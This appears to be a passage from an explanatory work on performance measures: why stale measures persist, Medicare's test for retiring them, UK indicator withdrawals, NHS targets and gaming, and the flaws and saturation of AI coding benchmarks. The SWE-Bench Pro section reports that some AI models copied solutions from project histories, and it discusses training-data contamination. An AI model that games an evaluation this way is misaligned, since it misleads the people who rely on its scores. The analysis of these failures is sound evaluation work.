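The clear-up rate was also still in use in 2012. Urlings used it as a possible indicator of the quality of police work because the study lacked data on other aspects, such as the information that police gave to prosecutors. Wiebrens sat on the study's advisory committee. Urlings also warned, among other things, that police capacity lags behind recorded crime and that the police had acquired more tasks.

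Urlings's own measure of productivity had a similar problem. It compared the cost of the police with four outputs: crimes recorded, crimes solved, traffic offences recorded and traffic accidents recorded. From 2006 measured productivity fell by 5.6% a year, mainly because the police were recording fewer crimes while their resources did not shrink. Urlings acknowledged that the country might have become safer, perhaps because the police had moved from catching criminals to preventing crime. Successful prevention lowers productivity on this measure because it leaves fewer crimes to record.

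### The American poverty line

The official US poverty line went out of date more slowly and has lasted longer. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, devised it in the early 1960s. A 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she took the cost of a cheap but adequate diet and multiplied it by three. The government made her line official in 1969 and has since adjusted it for little except inflation.

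Food's share of family budgets later fell to around an eighth, while the shares spent on housing and medical care rose. Orshansky's method would then have multiplied the cost of food by about eight. The official measure also compares the line with a family's cash income before tax. That left out little in the 1960s, but the government later gave much of its help to poor families as food benefits and tax credits, which aren't counted. A family whose cash income is $2,000 below the line still counts as poor if it receives $3,000 of food benefits. The old multiplier tends to understate poverty by setting the line too low, while leaving out benefits tends to overstate it. These errors need not cancel out, and they have grown at different rates, so even the trend is hard to interpret.

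Poor families did not cause any of this by responding to the measure. The government also knew about the problem. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a new measure in 1995. Since 2011 the Census Bureau has published a supplemental measure, which counts food benefits and tax credits, alongside the old one.

### Why measurers keep stale measures

The poverty line is hard to revise partly because many federal programmes use a version of it to decide who qualifies for help. A statistician who corrected the line would also change welfare policy, and legislators would have to approve the cost. Once a law or contract refers to a measure, the people best able to see its faults usually lack the authority to correct them.

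In companies the more common obstacle seems to be that nobody has the job of reviewing the measures. Kennerley and Neely (2002), in *A framework of the factors affecting the evolution of performance measurement systems*, observed that organisations were considering what to measure today but paying little attention to what they should measure tomorrow. In *Measuring performance in a changing business environment* (2003), they noted that many organisations had redesigned their measures to fit their current strategy, but few appeared to have a systematic process for keeping them up to date. Researchers had also tended to concentrate on design. Neely (2005) recalls that in the mid-1990s a dominant question in operations management was how to develop and introduce balanced sets of measures. If a company disbands the team that introduced its measures once they are in use, each manager can easily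 assume that somebody else is checking them.

Measures also depend on one another. In *The evolution of performance measurement systems in a supply chain*, Hald followed three measurement systems in the hearing-aid industry over time. The links between measures and who held the information both affected how the systems changed. A firm that wants to revise its late-delivery figure may find that a supplier owns the data, or that a bonus formula and two other indicators use the old figure.

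Replacing a measure can take years even when people agree that it is necessary, as happened with the Dutch police. In 1999 the minister and the police force managers agreed to have performance funding in place by 2001. An advisory report in the summer of 2001 proposed setting aside 2% of the police budget for it, but pointed out that the forces would first have to record crimes in the same way. According to Wiebrens, they still weren't doing so in the autumn of 2002. He complained that every attempt to learn how the police were performing produced working groups and steering groups, which had to agree on national definitions and get them into the various computer systems.

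Managers may also keep a measure because they have already spent money on it. This is a poor reason, since that money, which economists call a sunk cost, is gone whether or not the measure stays. The cost of new definitions, software and training is different because the organisation can still avoid it by keeping the measure. Managers can easily confuse the two in a budget meeting, where "we have invested a great deal in this system" can refer to either.

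People who read an outdated measure rarely notice that it is outdated. When the clear-up rate fell, the obvious explanation was that the police were doing worse, and only figures from outside the measure gave reason to doubt this. For this reason, Van Thiel and Leeuw recommend sources such as ombudsmen and client panels. A measurer who looks at only one indicator may respond to its decline by putting more pressure on the people it describes, without ever asking whether the indicator is still suitable.

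### The case for leaving a measure alone

Smith advised controllers to review their schemes constantly, and the briefing for NHS managers repeated the advice. But Goddard and Smith warned that constantly changing the measures would disrupt the work of people who collect the data and make trends hard to follow. Urlings had this difficulty with police records, which changed so often between 1955 and 2011 that a consistent series was hard to construct.

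Some discoveries are possible only because nobody revised the measure. In Vanity Fair, Gould pointed out that the rules and conditions of baseball had stayed constant enough during the century for comparisons to be meaningful. If the league had redefined a hit every ten years to keep up with the game, he could not have shown that the spread of batting averages had narrowed. A measurer who wants to know whether a measure has become less informative therefore needs a long record of it under the same definition.

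Stability also helps people interpret a figure from day to day. Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, gives the example of the charity United Way, which uses a painted thermometer to show how much of its annual target it has raised. People can tell that reaching half the target by the middle of the campaign is a good sign because they remember where the thermometer stood at that point in earlier years. Meyer notes that if the charity suddenly doubled or tripled its target, past experience might no longer be a reliable guide.

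A fixed definition also protects the public from the measurer. A minister who can redefine unemployment when the definition no longer fits the economy can also redefine it when the rate is embarrassingly high, and voters will find it hard to tell the difference. This risk is a reason to require good reasons and advance notice for a change, but it doesn't justify keeping a definition that everyone knows is wrong.

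Van Thiel and Leeuw report that Meyer and Gupta recommended several uncorrelated measures that vary but remain comparable, to try to get the advantages of both stability and change. This is difficult because each variation reduces comparability.

### Whether all measures run down

Meyer and Gupta argue that use itself tends to make measures less able to distinguish good performance from bad, but some measures, such as profit, seem to be exceptions. General Motors and DuPont began holding separate business units responsible for their own profits in the 1920s, and by the 1960s most large American firms had adopted the same structure. Profit still distinguishes successful units from failing ones. A plausible reason is that competition keeps creating new differences, as rivals appear and customers change their minds, while learning and selection remove the old ones. A settled group of schools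 has no comparable source of new differences in reading test scores.

Meyer also describes a small business, Envirosystems, whose measures worked very well. It leases temporary sewage treatment plants to places such as mobile home parks and construction sites. Its owner, Ed Moldt, tracks the number of new leases, leases ending, and postcards sent to consulting engineers newly listed in professional directories. Together these figures predict revenue over the next five to eight years to within 1 or 2%. The technology is stable, there is no real competition and customers cannot cancel their leases, so little from outside can change how much money a lease brings in.

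The example is weaker evidence against Meyer and Gupta than it seems. Moldt uses his figures to forecast one company's revenue, whereas a measure runs down when it no longer separates good performers from bad. If he owned fifty such companies and all learned to sign leases equally well, he could still predict each company's revenue from its number of new leases, but that number would no longer help him choose the best manager.

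The Dutch police figures show differences shrinking for a reason other than those Meyer and Gupta give. Wiebrens divided the regional forces into five groups, from the most urban to the most rural. In 1996 the groups' averages ranged from 270 to 324 cell days per budget unit, and by 2001 only from 245 to 252. Forces could hardly have been learning to do well on a measure that was new in 2002, and nobody had closed the weak ones. The groups converged because the most productive groups declined the most. Individual forces still ranged from 206 to 315 in 2001, so the measure could still distinguish between them, though it barely distinguished urban groups from rural ones.

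Shrinking differences therefore do not prove that using a measure has made it less informative. The choice of examples can also mislead in either direction. Measures that have lasted a century will look durable, because organisations may have dropped the ones that failed early, and a researcher who looks for measures with a narrowing spread will find some by chance. A fairer test would start with all the measures that a group of organisations introduced in a given year, including those they later abandoned, and compare how quickly the true spread shrank where pay depended on the figures and where nothing did.

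## When to retire a measure and what follows when one is dropped

A health authority reviewing an old measure may keep it even though it no longer separates good care from bad, which wastes staff time and leads to false conclusions. If the authority drops a measure that was still useful, care may get worse without anyone measuring the decline.

The second mistake is easy to make because a measure that is no longer useful can look the same as one that is working. If nearly every practice checks the blood pressure of 98% of its heart patients, the figure no longer helps tell the practices apart. Doctors may be checking out of habit and would continue without the measure, or they may be checking only because somebody counts. Figures collected while the measure is in force can't show which explanation is right.

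The better choice therefore depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose collecting the figure costs £50,000 a year, and the authority sees an 80% chance that the habit would last without it. The authority values the harm to patients from a lapse at £400,000 a year. Dropping the measure then has an expected cost of a fifth of £400,000, or £80,000, so keeping it is better than dropping it without further checks, even though it is probably useless. The authority could do better by dropping the measure and checking a sample of records for £10,000. If the sample revealed a lapse within three months, the expected cost would be £10,000 plus a fifth of the £100,000 harm over that period, or £30,000, leaving aside the cost of bringing the measure back.

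### Medicare's test for topped-out measures

Federal regulations govern how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, retires measures. eCFR's *Requirements under the Hospital Outpatient Quality Reporting (OQR) Program* gives the rules in force for outpatient departments in June 2026. A measure stays in the programme unless CMS removes it, and CMS must normally invite public comment first. If collecting the data might endanger patients, CMS suspends the measure immediately.

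In all other cases CMS weighs eight factors. One is that the measure has "topped out", meaning that hospitals' performance is so high and unvarying that nobody can draw meaningful distinctions from it. Four others are that better scores do not lead to better outcomes, that the measure no longer matches clinical guidelines, that it has harmful side effects, and that it costs more than it is worth. The last three are the availability of a measure that applies more broadly, one that is closer in time to the outcome patients want, and one that is more strongly associated with that outcome.

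Only topping out has a numerical definition. A measure is topped out if its scores at the 75th and 90th percentiles differ by no more than two standard errors of the full data set and its truncated coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, calculated without the extreme scores) is 0.10 or less.

Take twenty hospitals that give a recommended drug to the following percentages of their patients:

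80, 91, 93, 94, 95, 95, 96, 96, 96, 97, 97, 97, 97, 98, 98, 98, 99, 99, 99, 100

The 75th percentile is 98 and the 90th is 99, a difference of 1 point. The standard deviation is 4.3, so the standard error is 4.3 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.96. The difference is less than twice the standard error, 1.9, so the first condition is met. For the second, CMS discards the lowest and highest 5% of scores, here the 80 and the 100. The other eighteen have a standard deviation of 2.2 and a mean of 96.4. Their coefficient of variation is therefore about 0.02, which meets the second condition, so the measure has topped out.

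One of these hospitals still fails to give the drug to a fifth of its patients. The first condition compares good hospitals with very good ones, and the second excludes the worst score. The bad hospital's score also raises the standard error, which makes the first condition easier to meet. An official looking for hospitals in trouble would have good reason to keep this measure, and the regulation forbids CMS to remove a measure based on a single factor.

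The number of hospitals also affects the result. If each score above occurred a hundred times, for a total of 2,000 hospitals, the standard error would fall to about 0.09. A difference of 1 point would then be far too large for the measure to count as topped out, even though hospitals varied as much as before.

CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) applied the test to fourteen measures of kidney dialysis clinics, and none met both conditions. One measure was the share of patients who received at least a minimum dose of dialysis. Its 75th percentile was 96.0%, its 90th was 97.7%, and its coefficient of variation was only 0.04. But because there were 6,101 clinics, the standard error was 0.084, and the 1.7-point difference between the percentiles was about ten times the permitted maximum. With the same spread among fifty clinics, the measure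 would have met both conditions.

The second condition depends on whether CMS counts successes or failures. On average, about 11% of patients received dialysis through a catheter, which clinics try to avoid, and the truncated standard deviation was 4.78 percentage points. CMS used the 89% without a catheter, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.05. Using the 11% would have given 0.42.

The table of results also seems to contain an error. For the readmission ratio, it lists a standard deviation of 0.21 and a mean of 0.969, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.22, more than twice the limit. The table lists the coefficient as less than 0.01 and marks the condition as met, perhaps because someone divided by 100 one time too many. The ratios for infections, transfusions and hospital admissions show the same pattern. The conclusion still holds, but only because all fourteen measures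 failed the first condition.

A separate programme, which adjusts hospitals' pay according to their scores, uses the same two-part definition in its eCFR entry and also leaves each removal to case-by-case judgement. CMS can revise a measure instead of removing it. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), published in July, announced changes to five measures of death rates. These measures had excluded patients in Medicare Advantage, a set of privately run plans that now covers more than half of the people on Medicare. CMS is adding these patients and shortening the period each figure covers from three years to two. The shorter period makes the figures more recent but increases the effect of chance, while adding patients reduces it.

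In the same rule, CMS dropped two measures of whether hospital patients received preventive treatment against blood clots and adopted a measure of how many patients develop clots after surgery. Counting clots comes closer to what patients care about, but it also brings back the problem of case mix.

### When Britain stopped paying for an indicator

Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid British general practices according to their scores on a list of indicators. *How to identify when a performance indicator has run its course* (Reeves, Doran and colleagues, 2010) explained why eight clinical indicators were chosen for removal in April 2011. All eight concerned processes of care. The median practice achieved them for more than 95% of its patients, and the middle half of practices fell within 4.5 percentage points of one another. Neither the rates nor the variation between practices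 had changed much since 2005–06.

Reeves and colleagues also checked how many patients the practices had left out. A practice may "except" a patient from an indicator, for instance because the patient is extremely frail or cannot take a certain drug. Exceptions can make a high score misleading. A practice with 100 patients that excepts 30 and treats 68 of the other 70 scores 97%, even though 32 patients have gone without treatment. The median exception rate for the eight indicators was below 5%, so the high scores covered nearly all patients.

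These criteria describe an indicator while practices are still paid for it. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened after the payments ended. It followed 644 practices through withdrawals in 2006 and 2011 and compared scores after each withdrawal with those that earlier trends predicted. Performance generally stayed stable.

That result is reassuring, but the 2011 withdrawals were a mild test of what happens when an indicator is dropped. Several of the withdrawn indicators had paid practices for measuring blood pressure or cholesterol, and the scheme still paid them for keeping both under control. A practice that stopped measuring a patient's blood pressure could not have shown that it was under control, and would have lost the payment for controlling it. Kontopantelis and colleagues also had only one year of data after the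 withdrawals.

In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), Minchin and colleagues compared twelve indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them, across 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Scores on all twelve fell in the first year, while scores on the six changed little. A decline across general practice would probably have lowered both groups, so the loss of payment is the most likely cause.

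The size of the fall depended heavily on how the information reached the patient's record. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, while thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a fall in recorded tests mostly means doctors ordered fewer tests. Advice enters the record only if the doctor types it in, so doctors may have given as much as before and stopped noting it.

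The comparison makes it likely that much of the 62-point fall was a loss of recording, but does not show how much. Doctors may find it easier to skip a conversation than a blood test. Some of the advice recorded before 2014 may also have been little more than a ticked box, in which case the payment had bought only records and patients lost nothing when it ended. Medical records cannot distinguish these cases, though interviews with patients could have.

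Even a figure based on laboratory results needs careful interpretation. The share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7 percentage points. An untested patient cannot count as controlled, so the share can fall because tests are missing, even if nobody's cholesterol rose.

Both withdrawals took effect everywhere at once, so researchers had no practices still receiving the payment to compare against. If the health service had first withdrawn each indicator in a randomly chosen half of its regions, it would have had a much better comparison at little extra cost, and could have restored the payment if care had suffered. A larger opportunity arose in April 2025, when the English scheme retired 32 of its 76 indicators and moved much of the money to preventing heart disease and strokes.

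Ending a payment also does not necessarily end the measurement. Researchers could detect the fall after 2014 because practices kept electronic records for their own use. If a hospital fills in a form only for the authority, the data end with the measure, and a later decline in care would not appear in the figures.

### SWE-bench Verified

AI developers have had to make the same choice much faster. SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task is based on a problem that was reported in one of twelve public Python projects and later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of tests the model cannot see. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

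Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers assigned to each task, and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon quoted the score whenever they released a model. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark eighteen months after publishing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

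OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had left out. One such task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

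The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where flaws are most likely. If the other 362 tasks are sound, the benchmark has 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the total. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would then score 83.6%, so a best score of 80.9% left very little room to measure further progress.

The other problem was contamination: the models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task test. One of them required a parameter that was not clear from the task description, and the model's written reasoning included details about it from the project's release notes.

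To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns about each task. In some cases, all three could reproduce an original fix or wording from a task description. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The test showed that models from all three companies were contaminated, but not how many points this added to their scores.

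Unfair tests therefore pushed scores down while contamination pushed them up. The two errors could cancel out and leave a model with roughly the right score, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but it was less frequent and less severe. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken.

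| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter picked out |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by AI agents under a researcher's supervision; 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a different audit, which covered the whole set and found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Without those tasks, its two counts drop to about 23% and 25%, near the top of the other audit's range. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

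The best score, 80.3%, amounts to 587 passed tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unflagged, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, can account for up to 69 of these. At least 36 others were on tasks with faults such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. A model might pass such a task by guessing or remembering what the tests require.

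A model might also look the answer up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. By the river test, unfair or lenient tests are the measurer's failure, since they would distort a model's score even if no one tried to raise it. Copying an answer is the model's response to being measured, though the designer made it possible by leaving the answers accessible. Contamination can be either kind of failure, since a developer who trains on all public code may never have thought about the benchmark, while one who seeks out its answers is gaming it.

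The flaws alone cannot explain the rise, because the tasks were the same at the end as at the beginning. In the worst case, the earlier model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the later one passed them all. The earlier model would then have passed 170 of the 482 sound tasks, and the later one 338. So if the engineers sorted the tasks correctly, the pass rate on sound tasks rose from at most 35% to at least 70%. Contamination and copying could have contributed to that gain, and only testing on new tasks that no model has seen can show by how much. But dismissing the whole rise because 30% of the benchmark was broken would have been a larger mistake than taking it at face value.

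The same arithmetic suggests that OpenAI could have repaired the benchmark instead of abandoning it, by publishing a score on the sound tasks alone. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) similarly asks that every leaderboard come with audit results, checks for leaked answers, a list of hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. But if people identify bad tasks by which ones models fail, they will remove some that are merely hard, and the score will rise. The cleaner subset would also be just as public as the original.

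OpenAI sells models and helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was judging a test on which its own products compete. But its criticism was partly against its own interest, since it had to admit faults in its own benchmark and later in its own advice. Finding fault with an old measure is also a different task from vetting a new one. OpenAI had reason to think that SWE-bench Pro suffered less from contamination, but it completed its detailed audit of Pro's tasks only after recommending the benchmark.

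### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark with no flaws can also stop being useful when the best models all do equally well on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its results can't reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may make the benchmark informative again.

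They measured this with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

Consider a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023,

so R is about 1.7 and the index is 0.05, which is low. But Akhtar and colleagues did not divide by the number of questions. They divided by its square root, here 20, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. The standard error then becomes 0.10, R falls to 0.39 and the index rises to 0.86, which is high.

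With this method, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Calculating the divisor with or without the square root made little difference to the benchmarks' ranking (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

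Of benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. The trend in the index with age was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a model that included all the factors. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Benchmarks with secret questions seemed to saturate as much as public ones, but the sample contained only four, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

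Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If a valid benchmark tests whether models can add two numbers and every model scores 100%, then the models can add. Like the city's reading test, the benchmark is no longer useful for ranking, but a developer may still want to run it on each new model in case that model has lost the ability.

### Proposals for retiring benchmarks

CMS can remove its own measures, but nobody has that authority over AI benchmarks in general. Anyone can keep quoting a benchmark score after the benchmark's makers have lost interest in it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little incentive to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good, and that the benchmark's makers may want to protect their reputations.

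One proposal lists seven grounds for retiring a measure: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, too many wrong answers in the answer key, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and a change in what words or labels mean. Errors in an answer key can be concentrated in one section. A study cited in the proposal found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, against 6.49% of questions in the test as a whole. A user could drop the virology section and keep the rest.

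Under the proposal, whoever retires a benchmark would assess it, publish a report and notify its users. The report would give the reasons, a timetable, an alternative, and advice on interpreting old results. If the makers were no longer working on the benchmark, a government body or an industry group could do this instead, and the makers could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. They do not specify how saturated or contaminated a benchmark has to be, so people applying their criteria would still have to discuss whether to retire it, whereas Medicare's numerical test can decide the question.

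Their own example, a partly fictional report dated May 2025, shows how hard it is to name a safe alternative. The report retires flawed parts of the original SWE-bench and recommends SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI gave up on nine months later.

Some measures need a new threshold more than a new definition. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training methods improve, so this threshold goes out of date even if every developer reports honestly and nobody trains a smaller model to stay below it. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, well below the threshold.

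Article 51(3) of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does so by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. This is far quicker than amending the Act itself. The Act also allows officials to correct errors in individual cases, which limits the damage from a somewhat outdated threshold. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks the Act is meant to address.

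### How often to review

According to the chart in Goddard and Smith's briefing for NHS managers, constant review helps with seven of their nine unintended consequences and worsens none. This is consistent with their warning against constant change, because a review doesn't have to lead to a change. A yearly check that nearly always leaves a measure alone takes little effort and does not break the time series.

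How often a measure needs review depends on how quickly it can go wrong. A benchmark whose best score can rise by 57 points in eight months needs a review every few months. A hospital's death rate probably needs only a yearly review, and a faster cycle would be difficult anyway because the clot-prevention measures that CMS dropped in July 2026 will count until the fiscal year 2030 payments.

When a change is necessary, measurers can avoid much of the disruption by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. If a gynaecology department's day-case rate is 43% under the old definition and 60% under the new one in the same year, 17 points of the apparent improvement came from the change in definition. Similarly, San Joaquin and colleagues recommend giving benchmarks version numbers so that nobody compares scores from different versions. Parallel running is a lot of work when clerks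 have to fill in both forms by hand. There is much less reason to skip it for an AI benchmark, because a developer can run an old model on the new tasks in an afternoon.

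## Complacency when a target or an average is reached

A valid, accurate and up-to-date measure can still do harm if people stop trying, or stop asking questions, once the figure looks good enough. Goddard and Smith link complacency to comparison with others, whereas Li and Evans include any loss of ambition caused by believing that performance is satisfactory. A hospital that met a fixed target and then relaxed while all the others overtook it would be complacent by Li and Evans's definition but not by Goddard and Smith's.

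A measurer can also lose interest in inquiring further, as BP's executives did when injury rates at Texas City fell. Suppose a health authority wants 90% of emergency patients to leave the department within four hours. One hospital reaches 90% and stops trying to get faster. Another stays in the middle of the league table because its managers want to avoid attention. The authority sees that both have met the target and cancels its visits to them. By the river test, the two hospitals are responding to being measured, while the cancelled visits are the measurer's failure. The authority also helped cause the hospitals' behaviour by choosing the target level and paying attention only to the worst performers. The hospital that stopped at 90% may not have failed at all if its staff turned to something more useful.

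### A bonus for reaching the target

Whether a hospital keeps trying depends partly on how far it is from the target. Suppose an emergency department receives £100,000 if at least 90% of its patients leave within four hours. Let m be the percentage it would achieve in a year of average luck, and suppose that luck moves the actual result up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If luck follows a bell curve, then

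chance of the bonus = Φ((m − 90) ÷ 2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre.

| Result in an average year (m) | Chance of the bonus | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Almost none | Less than £1 |
| 88% | 16% | About £15,000 |
| 90% | 50% | About £19,000 |
| 92% | 84% | About £9,000 |
| 96% | 99.9% | About £100 |

Suppose also that each extra point costs £10,000 in overtime. A department at 88% can reach 92% for £40,000. This raises its chance of the £100,000 bonus by 68 percentage points, which is worth £68,000, so its managers have good reason to try harder. A department at 80% would have to spend £120,000 to reach 92%, for an 84% chance of the bonus. No smaller improvement would pay for itself, so its managers may give up. Doubling the bonus would make the attempt worthwhile.

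A department at 96% has almost nothing to gain from another point, so the bonus gives it no reason to improve. It was already reaching 96% without the bonus, so it will slip only if its staff have a better use for their effort or if good results count against it. Suppose the hospital can also earn a bonus for planned operations, and the staff time needed for each point in the emergency department would earn £10,000 in the operating theatres. Moving enough staff to bring the emergency department down to 92% would then gain the hospital £40,000 and cost it £16,000 in expected bonus. The staff might still refuse because they dislike keeping patients waiting. They might also ease off to rest, but they could have done that before the bonus existed, so rest explains a slip only if the bonus replaced some stronger pressure to do well.

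The ratchet effect applies again if the authority sets next year's target at this year's result, because good results then count against the department. A department that performs equally well in both years has an even chance of the second bonus instead of near certainty, which costs it about £50,000.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives a simpler account of these threshold effects, in which a target pushes units below it to improve and gives units above it a perverse incentive to let their performance fall to the standard, so results crowd towards the target. The bonus example supports this account for units just below the target. It also suggests that units far below the target may not move towards it, and that units above it need some further reason to let their performance fall.

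Bevan and Hood add that a threshold can penalise an excellent performer that has a few failures and reward a mediocre one. If the target is that nobody waits more than twelve months for an operation, a hospital where nearly all patients wait one month but three wait thirteen fails, while a hospital where everybody waits eleven months passes.

Two remarks from Li and Evans's interviews in Ontario fit the example. An official at the agency said that some regional networks were not strongly motivated to work towards a provincial benchmark they thought they would never reach. Someone at a network described neglecting an indicator on which the region had little hope of doing well because of its difficulties, and concentrating on others to avoid coming fourteenth in the ranking. These people were moving their effort to where another point was worth more, though we cannot tell from two remarks how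 common this was.

### Star ratings and the middle of the table

The NHS managers who were happy to be in the middle of the range gave their interviews before the English health service had a single overall rating. Goddard and Smith mention many such managers but don't give a number or compare their later results with anyone else's. The interviews are therefore evidence of an attitude, but its effect on patients is unknown.

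In 2001 Goddard and Smith saw a similar risk in a planned system of traffic-light ratings. An organisation would be green if it met all the core national targets and was in the top quarter for overall performance, and yellow if it met all or most of the targets but was not in the top quarter. They thought yellow organisations might become complacent unless the rewards for turning green made the extra effort worthwhile.

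The government instead introduced star ratings, which gave every NHS organisation between zero and three stars each year. *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement*, by Smith, Mossialos and colleagues, reports that the rating combined about forty indicators. The most important were about ten key targets, mainly for waiting times, while clinical quality counted for little. Senior managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs, and the best hospitals could apply for foundation status, which brought more independence from central control. Public Finance's *Chis ratings get mixed response* reports that four trusts dropped from three stars to two in 2003 and became ineligible for foundation status.

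Highly rated trusts did not necessarily become complacent. The University of York's *York research reveals problems with NHS star ratings* (2005) summarises a study led by Russell Mannion, which found that the desire to keep a high rating put heavy demands on staff, sometimes with uncomfortable levels of pressure and coercion. A trust could lose its stars the following year, so its managers had reason to stay well above the threshold. Some of this pressure led to gaming rather than better care, and staff at one highly rated hospital admitted manipulating data to improve its rating.

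The ratings also seem to have ended a much older complacency about long waits, which had been chronic in the NHS for forty years. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than twelve months for a planned admission. Bevan and Hood put the share of waiting patients who had waited that long at 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Some of the English improvement may have been false, since auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. But misreporting on that scale could hardly explain such a large difference between the countries.

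How well ambulance services performed against a target depended heavily on the reward for meeting it. From 1996 they had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. When the target became important for star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70% by the end of the year. Bevan and Hood conclude from the results that services tried to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it.

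The location of depots may also explain why services did not go far beyond 75%. Critics alleged that some services had moved depots from rural areas to towns, where more patients live within eight minutes of an ambulance. This would raise the percentage at first but limit any further rise, because ambulances could not reach rural patients within eight minutes. Such a service might stay near 75% however hard its crews worked.

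### Telling a halt from a false record

A figure that settles at the target may also be false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes.

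Suppose a service has a target of reaching 75% of patients in time. Each year it reaches 70% and its staff alter the records of another 5%, so it reports 75%. An official may conclude that the service has become complacent, although it has never met the target and may be struggling to do so. Urging it to be more ambitious would only encourage staff to alter more records.

A spike does not prove that anyone has altered records. Emergency departments had a smaller peak at four hours, and some of it could have been real, because a doctor who sees that a patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes may hurry to treat them so that they leave before the deadline. An official who finds a spike therefore needs a second source of information, preferably one the hospital does not control.

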